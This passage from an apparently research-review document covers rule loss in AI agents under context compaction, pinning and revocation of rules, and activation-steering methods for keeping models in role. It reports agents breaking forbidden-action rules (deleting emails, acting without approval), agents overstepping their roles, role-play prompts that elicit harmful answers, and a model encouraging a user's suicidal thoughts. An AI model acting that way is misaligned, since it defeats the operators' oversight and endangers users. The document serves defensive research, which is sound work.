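4. The agent carries on. At the next compaction, the model summarises the first summary along with everything that has happened since.

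At turn 150, the summary might read: "Shelters 1 to 3 have supplies. Convoy 14 is ready with insulin for shelter 5. The northern road is open. Next: dispatch convoy 14." Every statement is true, but the summary omits the approval rule, so an agent that follows it will break that rule.

The rule would have been safer in the system prompt, which most harnesses leave out of the summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave three models the same rules in different places and then compacted the history. Violations did not increase when the rules were in the system prompt, but rose by 50 percentage points when they were in a user's message, 45 when they were in a memory entry and 33 when they were in a tool's output.

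### Why summaries keep the task and drop the rules

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what the agent needs to continue. That includes the task but not the rules, since an agent that doesn't know its rules can still continue, though wrongly. To see which instructions disappear, they extracted 269 instructions still in force from 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent, and had a judge model look for each one in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven.

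| Kind of instruction | Equivalent in the flood mission | Share missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Supply shelters 1 to 6 | 6.2% |
| How to work | Get approval before each convoy leaves | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Do not book aircraft | 36.8% |

A second judge model found more losses overall (24.5% instead of 19%) but much the same pattern.

The agent can also recover some kinds of information more easily than others. After compaction, the flood agent can look up the depot's stock and each truck's position, but it can't look up the approval rule if the officer gave it only in conversation. The agent also can't tell from the summary that a rule is missing.

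### What agents do once the rule has gone

Chen tested the effect on behaviour with nine tasks. In each, the agent receives a rule, does enough other work to force a compaction and is then asked to do something the rule forbids. In one task, the rule bans emails to anyone outside the company, and the request is to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Chen ran the tasks on seven models, with 189 runs in each condition and 1,323 in all.

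No model broke a rule still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Three judge models checked 81 of the compacted runs. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 runs where the summary had dropped it and in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it.

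Further tests suggested that the summary caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero. Dilution of attention therefore can't explain these violations, but the context was too short to rule it out on a long mission.

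Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke rules in 93% of runs with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but the differences are large. An operator might therefore reduce rule-breaking by having a different model write the summaries.

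Compaction most increased violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. These rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing secrets, which models often follow without being told. The flood agent's approval rule is also organisation-specific, since a model has no general reason to think that a convoy needs a signature.

Chen's tasks were severe because every run ended with a request to break the rule and the summaries had to be very short. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and the violation rate fell from 28% to 7%.

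Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, used longer histories and recreated Yue's case. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. After about 100,000 tokens the harness compacted the history, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. These included 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

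Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session the paper describes, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so a restated rule would conflict with the summary.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often summaries keep such instructions. They added one of 15 instructions to histories of chat, tool use or research, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. The methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions on average. For GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material and the prompt. But the researchers built the chat histories by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as no longer applying.

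That objection does not apply to their fourth set, which contained 126 instructions that people wrote in real software requests, each with the full record of an agent's work on that request. No method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions, far below the 81% in Salle and colleagues' sessions. This may be because those sessions came from Claude Code, a commercial agent, and their users kept talking to it. In Wang and colleagues' set, the user wrote one message at the start and roughly 100,000 tokens of work followed.

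Summaries kept far more instructions when the histories were shorter. On the tool-use material, the best methods kept about 90% of instructions from histories of 10,000 tokens. Changing the wording of the instructions helped less. With one summarising prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded instructions, 22.0% of those that began "This is an important constraint" and 24.1% of those with an added statement that they applied for the rest of the session.

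### Repeated compaction

The history of a 300-turn mission may be summarised many times. If a summary omits a rule, later summaries can't restore it unless something outside the summary states it again. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 sets of instructions for coding agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve each one five times in a row. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but it kept 53% of them after one round and 10% after five.

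If each round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, as the first did, only about 4% would have survived all five (0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04). About 10% survived, so rules that made it through the first round had about a 66% chance of surviving each later one (0.53 × 0.66⁴ ≈ 0.10). Some rules are evidently harder to lose than others. The test was harsher than most missions, because five halvings leave only 3% of the original text and the software cut off anything over the limit before scoring. A harness that reloads its instruction files after compaction would avoid this loss.

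Salle and colleagues found a similar decline in ordinary work. Their agents had to rebuild a command-line program from a copy they could run but not read. The first message gave three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the harness's summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

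Part of that rise probably reflects which models compacted most often. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted about five times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the late averages come mainly from models that dropped more rules from the start.

### Why task scores barely change

Despite these losses, compaction had little effect on how well the newer models did their tasks. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The exception was an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score for replicating research papers fell from about 0.60 at the higher thresholds to 0.38 at the lowest.

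The two findings are consistent because the score doesn't measure whether the agent follows the rules. In the programming task, the score is the share of tests that the finished program passes. An agent that has lost its history can reread its code, run the original program again and continue. It can't reread the three rules, but it doesn't need them to pass the tests, and an agent that secretly copied the original would also pass. The flood mission has the same weakness if its operators count only deliveries, because a truck that leaves without approval delivers as much insulin as one that leaves with it.

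Agents also don't necessarily break a rule when the summary drops it. In Salle and colleagues' programming runs, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Compaction can't explain most of Opus's violations either, since 10 of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule on the main tasks had done so before the first compaction.

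These rates are far lower than Chen's, largely because Chen's agents were always asked to do the forbidden thing, whereas a programmer may work for hours without any reason to go online. The risk from losing a rule depends on how often the rule applies. The flood agent's approval rule applies every time a convoy is ready, so losing it would probably cause a violation much sooner than losing a rule about an unlikely event.

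### Extracting and pinning rules

Asking for better summaries helps only a little. When Wang and colleagues specifically told the summariser to preserve such instructions, it still kept fewer than 40% of them on the chat material. Pinning is more reliable. The harness stores the exact text of a rule separately and puts it back after every compaction.

The harness first has to find the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a registry. After compaction, the new context is

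C(H) ⊕ S,

where H is the history, C(H) is its summary, S is the registry and ⊕ means that the harness joins the two texts. The registry held between 90.3% and 95.1% of the instructions, depending on the material, while the summaries alone held between 1.1% and 11.6%. Because the small model skips tool results, it needed at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

The researchers then asked a model to choose between two responses, one of which followed the instruction. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than chance, and between 93.4% and 96.3% of the time with the registry. The 13 sessions with deletions after a restated instruction show that an agent in the middle of a task can go wrong in more ways than a model answering a two-option question.

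Chen's version of pinning reduced violations after compaction to zero in all seven models. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history. But Chen's benchmark contained clear rules that the harness could quote. Pinning can't protect a rule that nobody stated or that the extractor missed.

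A quoted rule may also lose its meaning when the harness stores it apart from the conversation. If the registry stores "no convoy leaves without my approval", the agent may no longer be able to tell whose approval it needs. The entry should name the duty officer. If a rule calls for judgement, its entry should also include the reason and example given with it.

In Shah and Kathrotia's *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the harness extracts rules from trusted users' messages before the agent reads any outside material, so that a web page cannot add a rule. After each compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains every pinned rule, and ordinary code blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. A more elaborate system may add little when the rules are short. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) found no measured advantage for its own system, ControlCapsule,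 over replaying the exact text of the active rules and checking each action before the agent takes it.

### Treating rules as a distinct type

Zerhoudi and colleagues extend this idea to everything an agent stores. They sort each item into one of five types: constraints on what the agent may do, procedures for carrying out tasks, beliefs (facts the agent relies on), preferences (soft guidelines), and episodic items (records of past events). Their method, TypeCompact, keeps constraints and procedures in full, compresses beliefs and preferences, and reduces episodic items to placeholders.

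The smallest safe size for the stored text is

B_min = Σ |i|, summed over all constraints and procedures,

where |i| is the length of item i in tokens. If the flood agent has 400 tokens of constraints and 1,100 of procedures, B_min is 1,500. Given a limit of 1,200, TypeCompact reports that it can't compact the text safely, whereas an ordinary summariser would return 1,200 tokens with no warning that a rule had gone.

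TypeCompact kept all the constraints when it halved the text and 80% when it cut the text to a tenth. Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% and 24% at the same lengths. After five rounds of halving, TypeCompact still had 96% of the constraints. These figures count only rules that the classifier had labelled as constraints, so they leave out the method's main source of error, which is rules the classifier missed.

That error depends heavily on how a rule is worded. GPT-5.4-mini recognised every constraint in a test set when they were worded as commands, but only 62% when they were worded as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". The rate rose to 90% when the model was asked instead whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe. In the flood mission, a model might mistake "The duty officer signs off every convoy" for a description of office routine, so operators should write rules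 as commands.

Keeping rules in full also leaves less room for facts. When the researchers halved the text, TypeCompact kept 50% of beliefs, while cutting off the end of the text kept 75%. For the flood agent, a belief might be that the northern bridge is closed, and losing it would make the agent worse at adapting.

On 200 medical scenarios, agents made the right decision 97.0% of the time with TypeCompact and 92.5% with Sonnet's summaries. Cutting off the end of the text did just as well, at 98.0%, so these results don't show that sorting items by type is necessary.

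A method that takes less compute is to compress the text, search the original for words such as "never" and "must not", and put back any rules that were lost. With LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting less informative words, this raised the share of rules kept from 55% to 83% when the text was halved, and from 2% to 60% when it was cut to a tenth. The search misses rules worded as facts.

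### Placeholders and a journal

Much of an agent's history is tool results it no longer needs, such as file listings or truck positions. The harness can replace each old result with a short note that it has been cleared, and leave the users' messages untouched. In Salle and colleagues' version, the harness keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results, along with the name and inputs of every earlier tool call. Combining this clearing with ordinary summaries gave about the same task scores as summaries alone.

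Shah and Kathrotia cite an earlier experiment in which placeholders matched summaries on coding tasks at lower cost, and they infer that constraints are lost because the history is rewritten, not because it is shortened. The inference is weak because task scores are poor evidence of whether an agent follows its rules. Shortening can also lose constraints. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a method that kept only the last five turns, word for word, lost nearly every instruction given at the start. Placeholders protect a rule only if the message containing it stays in the context. They would erase a rule that the agent had read in a document through a tool. Once the remaining messages fill the context, the harness has to summarise anyway.

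The harness could instead save the whole history to a file and tell the agent where to find it. When Salle and colleagues tried this, the two newer models replicated research papers about as well as before, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Saving the history is unlikely to protect rules, because an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to search for it.

A structured journal is more useful, because the harness can read it and insert the rules that apply. For the flood mission, it might contain these entries:

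| Entry | Rule | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Dispatch a convoy only with the head of operations' approval | Head of operations, turn 40 | Revoked at turn 150 |
| 12 | Dispatch a convoy only with the deputy head's approval | Head of operations, turn 150 | In force |
| 13 | Send food to shelter 2 first | Manager of shelter 2, turn 161 | Request only |

The source column prevents the manager's request from being treated as an order. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which memory systems merged old entries and, in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model, kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Storing an authority label with each entry eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

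### Rules that have since been revoked

Pinned rules, like reminders, can go out of date, and every compaction would bring entry 7 back until somebody removed it. Marking the entry as revoked helps only if the software that retrieves it takes the mark into account.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this in five memory systems for agents. They stored a revoked rule and its replacement in each, asked an ordinary question and passed the results to one of nine models. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. No system enforced revocation in every case. Graphiti, and mem0 with a non-default setting, returned both rules and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. The agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

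Retrieval-based memory systems rank records by how closely they match the question, and an outdated rule can match as well as a current one. In the standard setup, the model then receives the text of each record without its date or status, so it can't tell which rule applies. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each record as the agent reads it and withholds any that have been revoked or that conflict with their replacements. The guard works only if the memory system provides each record's revocation status or if the old and new rules visibly contradict each other.

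Checking where a rule came from would not solve this problem. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a memory can become stale while the record of its origin stays correct. The head of operations did give the order in entry 7, but the agent would have to look up the current version to learn that the order no longer applies.

The harness also needs a way to recognise a genuine revocation. Chen placed a fake operator message withdrawing the pinned rule in the recent context. Agents then broke the rule in 17% of runs, and in 10% when the pinned text stated that nothing in the conversation could override it. A stronger warning might reduce that further, but it would also make agents more likely to ignore a real change of orders. Chen proposes keeping the operator's authority outside the text that the model reads. In the flood mission, the head of operations could log in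 to the approval register and record the handover, and the harness itself would then change the status of entry 7.

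## Steering the model's internal state towards a role

The model may fail to act on a rule even when the harness pins it word for word and keeps it up to date. Activation steering tries to solve this by adding a vector to the model's activations while it writes, which makes a chosen kind of behaviour more likely. APIs rarely allow this, so operators usually have to run the model themselves.

### How a steering vector works

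Many traits of a model's output, such as honesty or a readiness to refuse, correspond roughly to directions in its activations. Researchers find such a direction by comparing texts that differ in the trait. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the approach to Activation Addition, a 2023 method that took the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition, from 2024, averages the differences over many pairs, so that whatever is peculiar to one pair largely cancels out:

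v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation at a chosen layer for the text in pair i that shows the trait, hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the text that doesn't, and N is the number of pairs. To steer the model, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. In one pair, the activations are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, a difference of (2, 0). In a second pair, they are (2, 4) with it and (0, 2) without it, a difference of (2, 2). The steering vector is the average of the two differences, (2, 1). If the current token's activation is (1, 3) and α is 0.5, steering adds 0.5 × (2, 1) to get (2, 3.5), which the remaining layers then process.

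The software adds the steering vector to the model's activations for every new token, so the vector is as large at turn 300 as at turn 1, whereas the system prompt's share of attention shrinks as the context grows. The vector also takes up no room in the context. Its effect on behaviour may still vary, because the activations it changes depend on the context.

The effect of a steering vector depends on its direction and does not come merely from disturbing the model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Over 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, the learned vectors moved the probability of the target answer the intended way by 0.124 on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors built from the same pairs as the learned ones but with the labels shuffled. The choice of layer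 also matters. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

### Dynamic Role Activation Steering

Yang and colleagues applied the technique to roles in a method they released in October 2026, Dynamic Role Activation Steering (DRAS). The two texts in each of their pairs differ only in the role instruction. They ran the model on a subtask x with and without the instruction I for role r, took the activation of the last token each time, and averaged the differences over N subtasks:

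v_r = (1/N) Σ (h(xₙ, I_r) − h(xₙ)).

The vector is thus the average shift that the instruction causes. The instruction stays in the prompt, so adding the vector at a strength of 1 roughly doubles that shift.

A constant push might disturb an agent that is already doing its job, so DRAS varies the strength. For each token the model writes, it works as follows:

1. The software reads the activation h at one layer, which is layer 18 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B.
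2. A linear detector estimates the probability that the agent is overstepping its role, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The researchers fit the weights w and the number b in advance.
3. The software replaces h with h + αp v_r and lets the remaining layers continue.

Suppose the flood agent's role vector is (2, 1), its current activation is (1, 3) and α is 1.2, the value Yang and colleagues used for Qwen. If the agent is starting to write a helicopter booking and w·h + b is 1.1, then p is about 0.75. The software adds 0.9 times the role vector, and the activation becomes (2.8, 3.9). If the agent is choosing a truck and w·h + b is −3, then p is about 0.05, and the activation changes only slightly, to (1.12, 3.06).

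To train the detectors, the researchers ran 2,000 programming tasks and collected equal numbers of trajectories in which an agent did and did not overstep its role. They tested the method on 1,200 other software requests. In ChatDev, nearly all the overstepping came from the agents playing the chief executive, the chief product officer and the code reviewer, so the researchers steered only those three.

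With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of tasks with at least one overstep fell from 42.67% to 7.75%, and the number of overstepping trajectories fell from 987 to 132. In MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of tasks fell from 25.33% to 7.83%. The ChatDev results with Qwen also allow a comparison with other methods:

| Method | Tasks with an overstep | Quality | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
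| Role instruction only | 42.67% | 0.7552 | 341 s | 37,700 |
| Examples of good and bad conduct in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.8125 | 294 s | 31,900 |
| Judging and regenerating each answer | 15.25% | 0.8113 | 461 s | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning for each role | 11.50% | 0.8302 | 228 s | 26,100 |
| Steering switched on when p exceeds 0.5 | 9.83% | 0.8223 | 237 s | 27,600 |
| Constant steering | 5.92% | 0.8207 | 207 s | 22,800 |
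| DRAS | 7.75% | 0.8383 | 211 s | 24,300 |

The quality score averages three measures: whether the code is free of placeholders, whether the program runs, and how closely the code's embedding matches the request's.

Constant steering prevented the most overstepping because it does not depend on a detector that sometimes misses cases. But it occasionally produced meaningless text when the agent had been keeping to its role, which probably explains its lower quality. In the flood mission, an operator might accept somewhat clumsier reports to avoid a wrongly booked helicopter, but a garbled tool call would be harder to accept.

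Steering saved time mainly because the agents wrote less. An unsteered code reviewer, told only to comment, listed its suggestions and then wrote a new version of the program. With DRAS, it described what the programmer should add and stopped. Regeneration, a form of message-level correction, lets the agent finish the unwanted program before a judge rejects it, so the system uses computation on both the rejected response and its replacement. Fine-tuning was nearly as fast as DRAS once the mission began, but preparing each role took 374 petaFLOPs (quadrillion operations) against 42.9 for DRAS, and 45.3 GB of memory against 16.4 GB.

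In the code reviewer's case, the detector's estimate began to rise before the model had written anything outside its role. This is only one example, but it is encouraging because Yang and colleagues trained the detector on finished trajectories and use it on unfinished ones. They used GPT-4o to label overstepping. Its labels agreed with their manual labels in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the role, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the large reductions.

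The results are good evidence that steering can keep small models to narrow roles during short tasks. They provide little evidence about a five-day mission, because a typical ChatDev task took less than six minutes. DRAS could also hinder the agent if its role changed. If the head of operations authorised the flood agent to book helicopters on day four, the operators could switch the steering off at once, but enforcing the new boundary would require a new role vector and new labelled examples for the detector.

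### Finding the Assistant Axis

A role vector steers a model towards one role. Developers also train chat models to play a general-purpose character, the helpful assistant, and a model can drift from that too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the internal states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that measures how close a model is to this default character.

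The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and reviewer at the other. The models' default manner lay close to the evaluator end.

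The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of that direction. It is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average of the role vectors. The dot product of an activation with the axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, each up to 15 turns long. The models under test had no system prompt. They stayed within the usual assistant range when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

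The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend largely on the latest message, although that message also reflects the conversation so far. Returning to ordinary work can bring the model back to the assistant range. In one conversation, Qwen began as an insider-trading broker and supplied unethical information. After several practical questions, it was back in the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

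The stability of coding conversations appears to conflict with the drift that Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions, but their sessions were far longer, and they graded replies instead of measuring activations. Fifteen turns of coding advice may be too few to produce the same drift, or the drift may lie partly in directions that the axis doesn't capture.

The researchers also gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next. The further Qwen was from the assistant after the first turn, the more often it tended to give harmful answers, though the correlation was moderate. The choice of role also mattered. Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

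### Capping activations along the axis

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted value of h·v. Despite its name, the cap is a floor in this case. If h·v is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

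Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), τ is 1 and the activation h is (1, 0). Then h·v is 0.6, which is 0.4 below τ, so the software adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8). The new activation is (1.24, 0.32), and its dot product with v is 0.744 + 0.256 = 1. An activation of (1, 1) has a dot product of 1.4 with v, which is already above τ, so the software leaves it unchanged.

The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the values in the answers used to find the axis. Capping was useful only when it acted on several neighbouring layers, eight of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. The researchers tested it on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a prompt telling the model to play a character likely to answer it. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

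Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction still leaves at least about a quarter of the answers harmful. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, which tends to make the reported trade-off look better than it would on new tests.

They also replayed several conversations with capping. In one, the uncapped Llama had gradually begun to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The capped model recognised the distress and suggested turning to other people. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replay can't show how a person would have responded to the better replies. Still, capping may be useful in an agent that talks with frightened evacuees.

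### When the role conflicts with the default assistant

Capping stabilises the default assistant, whatever role the operator has assigned, and this can conflict with keeping the model in that role. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the assistant, the models took on assigned roles more fully. Asked for its name while playing a debugger, unsteered Qwen replied that it was Qwen, while steered Qwen said that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering did not produce a better debugger and led to mystical or theatrical prose.

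The conflict is probably slight for many working agents. A logistics planner has much in common with an analyst or a consultant, and doesn't need to invent a birthplace. Capped Qwen was still willing to play the insider-trading broker, but it steered the conversation towards legal alternatives. Problems are more likely when the job requires conduct an assistant normally avoids.

An extreme case is a model that plays a dissatisfied customer to test another agent. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and averaged the difference in activations. The resulting user vector pointed away from most assistant traits, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative. In simulated conversations, the model's activation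 along this vector weakened over successive turns, which is direct evidence that a role can fade from a model's internal state.

Steering along the vector strengthened the role but distorted it. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the average score for how much a message resembled a real user's rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Moderate steering slightly improved the model's predictions of when real users would abandon a conversation, but strong steering made it predict that they would leave far too early. In simulated maths lessons, uniform steering exaggerated the prompted behaviour by 17.9 percentage points compared with real students, and it could override a student's individual profile. A vector for "users in general" evidently suppresses some of the differences between users. Similarly, a vector for logistics officers in general might weaken a rule that applies only to this flood.

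*ANIMASK* (2026) gives evidence of the same conflict without any steering. Six models replayed forty stories as their characters. The personas remained recognisable, but the plots moved away from the originals. When the researchers removed the persona at individual decisions, they found that the model's default behaviour already covered most of what the persona called for, and that it limited the character's behaviour where the two differed. An agent may therefore sound like its role even when the model's default behaviour determines its actions.

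A vector made for a specific role should work better than the Assistant Axis. Song, Parwani and colleagues built one for each of 275 roles in OLMo-3-7B and tested them at four strengths. The role vectors averaged 63.2 for agreement with the role's profile, compared with 41.1 for steering along the Assistant Axis. However, 38 of the roles got worse on all six measures as the strength increased, so an operator has to choose the strength separately for each role. In *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) found that vectors for 29 roles also improved performance in the matching subjects and, unexpectedly, in some others.

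### Uniform and selective steering over several turns

An agent on a mission reads its own earlier output, so any damage from steering can build up. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared uniform steering with two selective methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. A system prompt told the model to be dishonest about a failure or dismissive of a distressed person, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion.

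The selective methods measure each token's position along the steering direction, ρ = h·v, where v has length 1. They act only if ρ is below a threshold m that separates good examples from bad ones. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves such a token to a fixed target s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v.

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects it across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v,

where α = 1 gives a full reflection. Suppose m is 2 and s is 5. A token at 1 moves to 5 under the target method and to 3 under the mirror method. A token at 1.9, only just on the wrong side, also moves to 5 under the target method, but only to 2.1 under the mirror method. Both methods leave a token at 2.5 alone, whereas uniform steering would move it too. Capping is equivalent to the target method with the target placed at the threshold.

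The researchers ran 20 five-turn conversations about the failures and 40 ten-turn conversations with the distressed person. All three methods restored the trait, and it persisted to the end, but their side effects differed. The model repeated its earlier sentences most under uniform steering and least under the mirror method. Uniform steering also made the model's text less coherent over the course of the ten-turn conversations and caused the largest loss on tests of general ability.

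Selective steering depends on a well-placed threshold. On Llama, the activations for many neutral texts fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the target method altered them too and reduced the model's general ability. The mirror method did better because it barely changes activations close to the threshold.

The experiments also show that steering can work against an agent's assignment. Herbster and colleagues applied the honesty vector to the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors have to deceive the other players. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with the target method and to 20% with the mirror method. Steering towards a usually welcome trait made these agents fail at their role. In all of these tests, steering overrode the prompt, so an operator who steers towards a trait should check that the agent's instructions never require the opposite.

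### Thresholds in other languages

The capping threshold can also be wrong for a whole language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent versions of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969, so chance explains little of the differences between languages.

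In each of the other 30 languages, the model's default state lay below the threshold calibrated in English. A cap set at that threshold, meant to leave the ordinary assistant unchanged, would therefore alter it in every language but English, and most strongly in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test the quality of capped replies, so how much the cap would harm them is unknown. If the flood agent writes to shelters in several languages, its operators should set a separate threshold for each language.

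The direction carried over to other languages better than the threshold did. In nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers by similar amounts whether the researchers used the English axis or the language's own. When they steered away from the assistant, harmful answers were slightly more common with the language's own axis, by 2.1 percentage points.

### From chat to agents

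Researchers usually choose a steering strength in short chats. An agent's context also contains tool descriptions, formatting rules and a history of results, so the same strength may have a different effect. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured the difference by steering models towards or away from refusing requests, both in single-turn chat and in an agent loop with simulated tools. In each setting, Pinto tried a range of strengths and estimated the one that produced half the maximum effect.

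| Model, steered towards refusal | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |

The units differ between models, so only the two numbers in each row can be compared with each other. As agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed a little over 60% of the steering strength they needed in chat. Llama needed about 20% more than in chat, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. At a strength of 25, Qwen2.5-7B would show less than half of the possible effect in chat and more than half as an agent.

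The evidence that an agent can need stronger steering comes from Llama alone, and the increase was no longer clearly different from zero when Pinto applied a stricter rule about which steering strengths to include. The decreases in the other two models are larger and better established.

Testing steering at only one strength in each setting can be misleading. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another. A researcher who saw only the first result could conclude that agent loops amplify steering, and one who saw only the second could conclude that they weaken it. The main difference between the settings is that the whole curve of effect against strength has shifted.

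Pinto could not find a rule that predicts the shift. Differences in activation size can't explain it, because they would have moved every model in the same direction, and the models did not all move the same way. Pinto's preregistered forecast for Gemma had the wrong sign. KV-cache contamination, in which stored entries from steered turns affect later turns, can't be the cause either, because the software recomputed the whole context at every turn. Pinto therefore advises testing the full range of steering strengths in the setting where the model will be used. For the flood agent, that means testing in its own harness with its own tools, and probably with a history of realistic length, since the effect could shift again between turn 5 and turn 212.

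### Losses of ability outside the tests

A strength that secures the role may still make the agent worse at its work. Raj, whose study appeared in November 2026, treats the choice of strength as a constrained problem, which he calls finding the behaviour–capability frontier: take the largest gain in the target behaviour that keeps the loss of ability within a budget. A strength α satisfies the budget ε if

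min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε,

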